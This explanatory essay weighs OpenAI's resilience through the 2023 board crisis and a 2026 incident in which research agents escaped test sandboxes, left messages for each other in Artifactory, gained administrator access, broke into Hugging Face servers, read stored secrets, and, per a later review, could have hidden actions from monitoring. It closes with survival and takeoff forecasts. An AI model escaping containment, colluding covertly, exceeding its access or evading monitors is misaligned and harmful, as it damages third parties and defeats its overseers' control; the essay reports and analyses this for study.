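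On Monday, OpenAI employees published a letter threatening to join them unless the directors resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a director had supported Altman's dismissal three days earlier. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman to return under a new board. Adam D'Angelo was the only director involved in the dismissal who kept his seat.

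The technology analyst Ben Thompson wrote on the Monday that one could argue Microsoft had acquired OpenAI for nothing, with no risk of an antitrust lawsuit. This was a reasonable reading of the announcements so far, but it was out of date by the following night. If the staff had carried out their threat to leave, OpenAI's absorption would have been one of the largest in the industry. Instead, the threat gave the board a strong reason to give in. This was close to one of Merton's self-defeating predictions, because the prospect of a mass departure helped to prevent it.

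OpenAI survived because its employees, investors and largest partner all wanted it to and could act within days. Employees had a financial motive as well as loyalty to Altman, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. They also risked little by signing, because Microsoft had offered them jobs.

The board's control over the chief executive was the part of OpenAI that failed first. The nonprofit board had the power to dismiss Sam Altman for the sake of OpenAI's mission, even if investors objected. It used that power, and most of its members then lost their seats. According to Romero, Sutskever later testified that he and Murati had been thinking for a year about removing Altman. That gave them plenty of time to prepare, but the directors still could not overcome opposition from the staff and Microsoft.

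A business can therefore be resilient even when the arrangements meant to restrain it are not. OpenAI's recovery in November 2023 is evidence that the company can survive a crisis, but the same events are evidence against its ability to stop a dangerous project that its staff and investors want to continue.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, inside isolated virtual computers ("sandboxes") that should have kept them off the internet. Many of the tasks were too hard for them, so they looked for answers elsewhere. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible.

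The table combines the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with details from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Artifactory is a service from which the sandboxes could install software.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note for other agents in Artifactory | Nothing |
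| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | One team noticed such behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know its significance |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | Received an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage | Rebuilt it, which happened to erase the agents' messages |
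| 8 July | Started a new message board and got back online | Restarted the tests |
| 10–13 July | Found Hugging Face credentials and broke into its servers | Had not yet detected the break-in |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own clusters | Received another alert and began stopping the tests |

OpenAI stopped the tests 54 days after the agents first reached the internet. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion three days earlier without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to Axios, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

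Perrow's theory fits the incident closely. The tests were supposed to be separate, but they all used Artifactory, which let the agents pass messages and combine their work. OpenAI fixed the outage without discovering the larger problem, and the agents had a new message board the day OpenAI finished the repair. The agents later read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. OpenAI needed meetings, investigations and handovers between teams to respond, while an agent could share a new exploit with the others within minutes.

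The incident also weakens the claim by Narayanan and Kapoor that AI's risks come mainly from deployment. The research model caused harm outside OpenAI before anyone had deployed it, so slow adoption gave Hugging Face no protection. They could reply that this was an ordinary security failure and that better use of known methods, such as giving each program only the access it needs, would have prevented it. OpenAI's account partly supports that reply, because the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT.

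### Pauses, repairs and another escape

OpenAI paused some training after the break-in, as Forlini (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI also cited early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. The pause covered only reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models intended for release, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking, which requires stronger safeguards.

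OpenAI also now requires automated monitoring of its strongest models' written reasoning whenever the models use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. If the monitor raises one of its most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company had improved the monitor using lessons from this incident, so it would probably do less well against an unfamiliar attack.

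In September another research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI contained it and paused training of its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, after OpenAI had used teams of agents to search for remaining escape routes and fixed the flaws they found. The August repairs did not prevent another escape, but OpenAI apparently reacted to this one much faster.

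Outsiders have had only a limited view of the repairs. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to review only the week from 7 to 13 July, so their review did not cover the missed warnings in May and June. In October the two groups reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would start working inside the company as assessors. If they are free to publish what they find, this is a more substantial change than a two-week pause.

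By early December, the incidents had not come close to putting OpenAI out of business. Its sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, less than two months after it admitted responsibility for the break-in. This is some evidence against the argument that markets punish unsafe companies, which Narayanan and Kapoor support with the case of Cruise, a self-driving car company that fell behind after losing its licence. OpenAI has not lost a licence, partly because it doesn't need one to train a model, although Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed it.

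OpenAI's more immediate trouble was commercial. It released its GPT-6.2 models on 17 November (Gupta, *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*), but its annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of the month, nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter. People familiar with the matter blamed a weak reception for the new models, not safety. Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price at one point but were 45% above it by 3 December.

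Even so, OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report that the company expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, or $3.3 billion a month. It would have to burn almost $14 billion a month to use up $130 billion by Mallaby's deadline. His forecast therefore looks even less likely than before, though some of that money may not be available to spend.

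### What three years of survival shows

We can roughly calculate how strongly OpenAI's survival suggests that it is resilient. Suppose a lab is either fragile, with a 40% chance of failing each year, or resilient, with a 5% chance. A fragile lab has a 22% chance of surviving three years (0.6³), and a resilient one has an 86% chance (0.95³). Three years of survival therefore favours resilience by about 4 to 1.

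Two people can learn the same amount from OpenAI's survival and still disagree about whether the lab is resilient. Someone who started out undecided should now be 80% sure that it is, and their estimate of its chance of failing in the next year should fall from 22.5% to about 12%. Someone who started out 80% sure that it was fragile should now be evenly split, and should still put its chance of failing at about 23%.

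The 40% rate makes survival look more informative than it is, because few careful critics would give a probability that high for every year. If a fragile lab has a 15% yearly chance of failing, three years of survival favours resilience by only 1.4 to 1, which should barely change anyone's confidence.

How a lab survived also matters. Suppose a fragile lab has a 60% chance of surviving a given year and a resilient one has a 95% chance. Suppose also that, if the lab survives, the chance that it had a near miss is 50% for the fragile lab and 10% for the resilient one. The chance of surviving the year with a near miss is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% for the fragile lab and 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5% for the resilient one, so such a year is evidence of fragility, by about 3 to 1. Whether November 2023 counts as a near miss is a matter of judgement, because OpenAI almost lost its staff but recovered in five days.

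The calculation assumes that every year tests the same weakness, so it fails when the next shock is of a new kind. OpenAI's funding rounds tested whether investors would keep paying, and the board crisis tested whether staff would stay. Neither tested whether the company could control its own agents, and it did poorly when those agents tested its control in 2026. If a lab's financial record is no evidence about a new danger, someone who began undecided should still put the chance of failure at the original 22.5%, not 12%.

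Even the 22.5% figure depends on the 40% and 5% rates applying to the new danger, and they might not. A lab that can raise money in any market may have no defence against a court order to stop training, the theft of its best model or an accident that kills people. Some strengths do carry over, such as cash, capable staff and the goodwill of large partners, so the past is still some evidence, though it is much better evidence about the next funding round than about the next escape. OpenAI warns that "future incidents may not resemble this one".

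Organisations seem to adapt best when a problem is visible early and someone with the power to fix it would gain by doing so. A cash shortage meets both conditions, because managers can see it coming for months and investors may profit from solving it. The agents' message board met neither, because the team that noticed it in May did not get the warning to the people who could have acted on it, and stopping the tests would have caused a delay for no obvious benefit. The likelihood of adaptation should therefore greatly lower our confidence in a forecast of bankruptcy by a particular month, but lower it much less for a forecast of a serious accident.

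### Effects on takeoff forecasts

Resilient labs make a rapid takeoff more likely, because financial trouble is less likely to interrupt their research. The effect is smaller if rivals can replace a failed lab. In 2023 OpenAI's staff were ready to continue the same work at Microsoft, so the end of the company might have delayed research by only a few months. Continued investment in the industry therefore matters more for takeoff than continued investment in OpenAI.

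Slow adoption delays the effects of a takeoff outside the labs. It does not directly slow AI research, since a lab can use its own systems as soon as they work. But labs need paying customers to fund more computing power, so if businesses took decades to adopt AI, revenue might stall and research would slow with it. One flat quarter at OpenAI is too little evidence that this is happening, especially since Anthropic has been growing fast.

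Deliberate pauses can delay takeoff, which is why the AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody slows down. The pauses of 2026 were short. If a forecaster gave a 60% chance of takeoff beginning in 2027, spread evenly over the year, and every leading lab then stopped for six weeks, the chance of it beginning by the end of December would fall by about seven percentage points, to 53%. OpenAI continued some research during its pauses, and its competitors were not bound by them, so their effect was probably much smaller. A year-long pause by every leading lab would move the whole forecast out of 2027.

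These effects can offset each other. Suppose a takeoff by the end of 2028 has a 30% chance if investors keep funding AI and a 10% chance if they don't. If the chance of a funding collapse is 40%, the overall chance of a takeoff is 22%. Evidence that the industry is resilient might cut the chance of a collapse to 10%, which would raise the overall chance to 28%. If there is also a 25% chance of a pause long enough to prevent a takeoff by then, the overall chance falls to 21%, slightly below the original 22%. Someone who argues that resilient institutions make a takeoff less likely needs to explain whether they expect those institutions to keep AI research going or to stop it.
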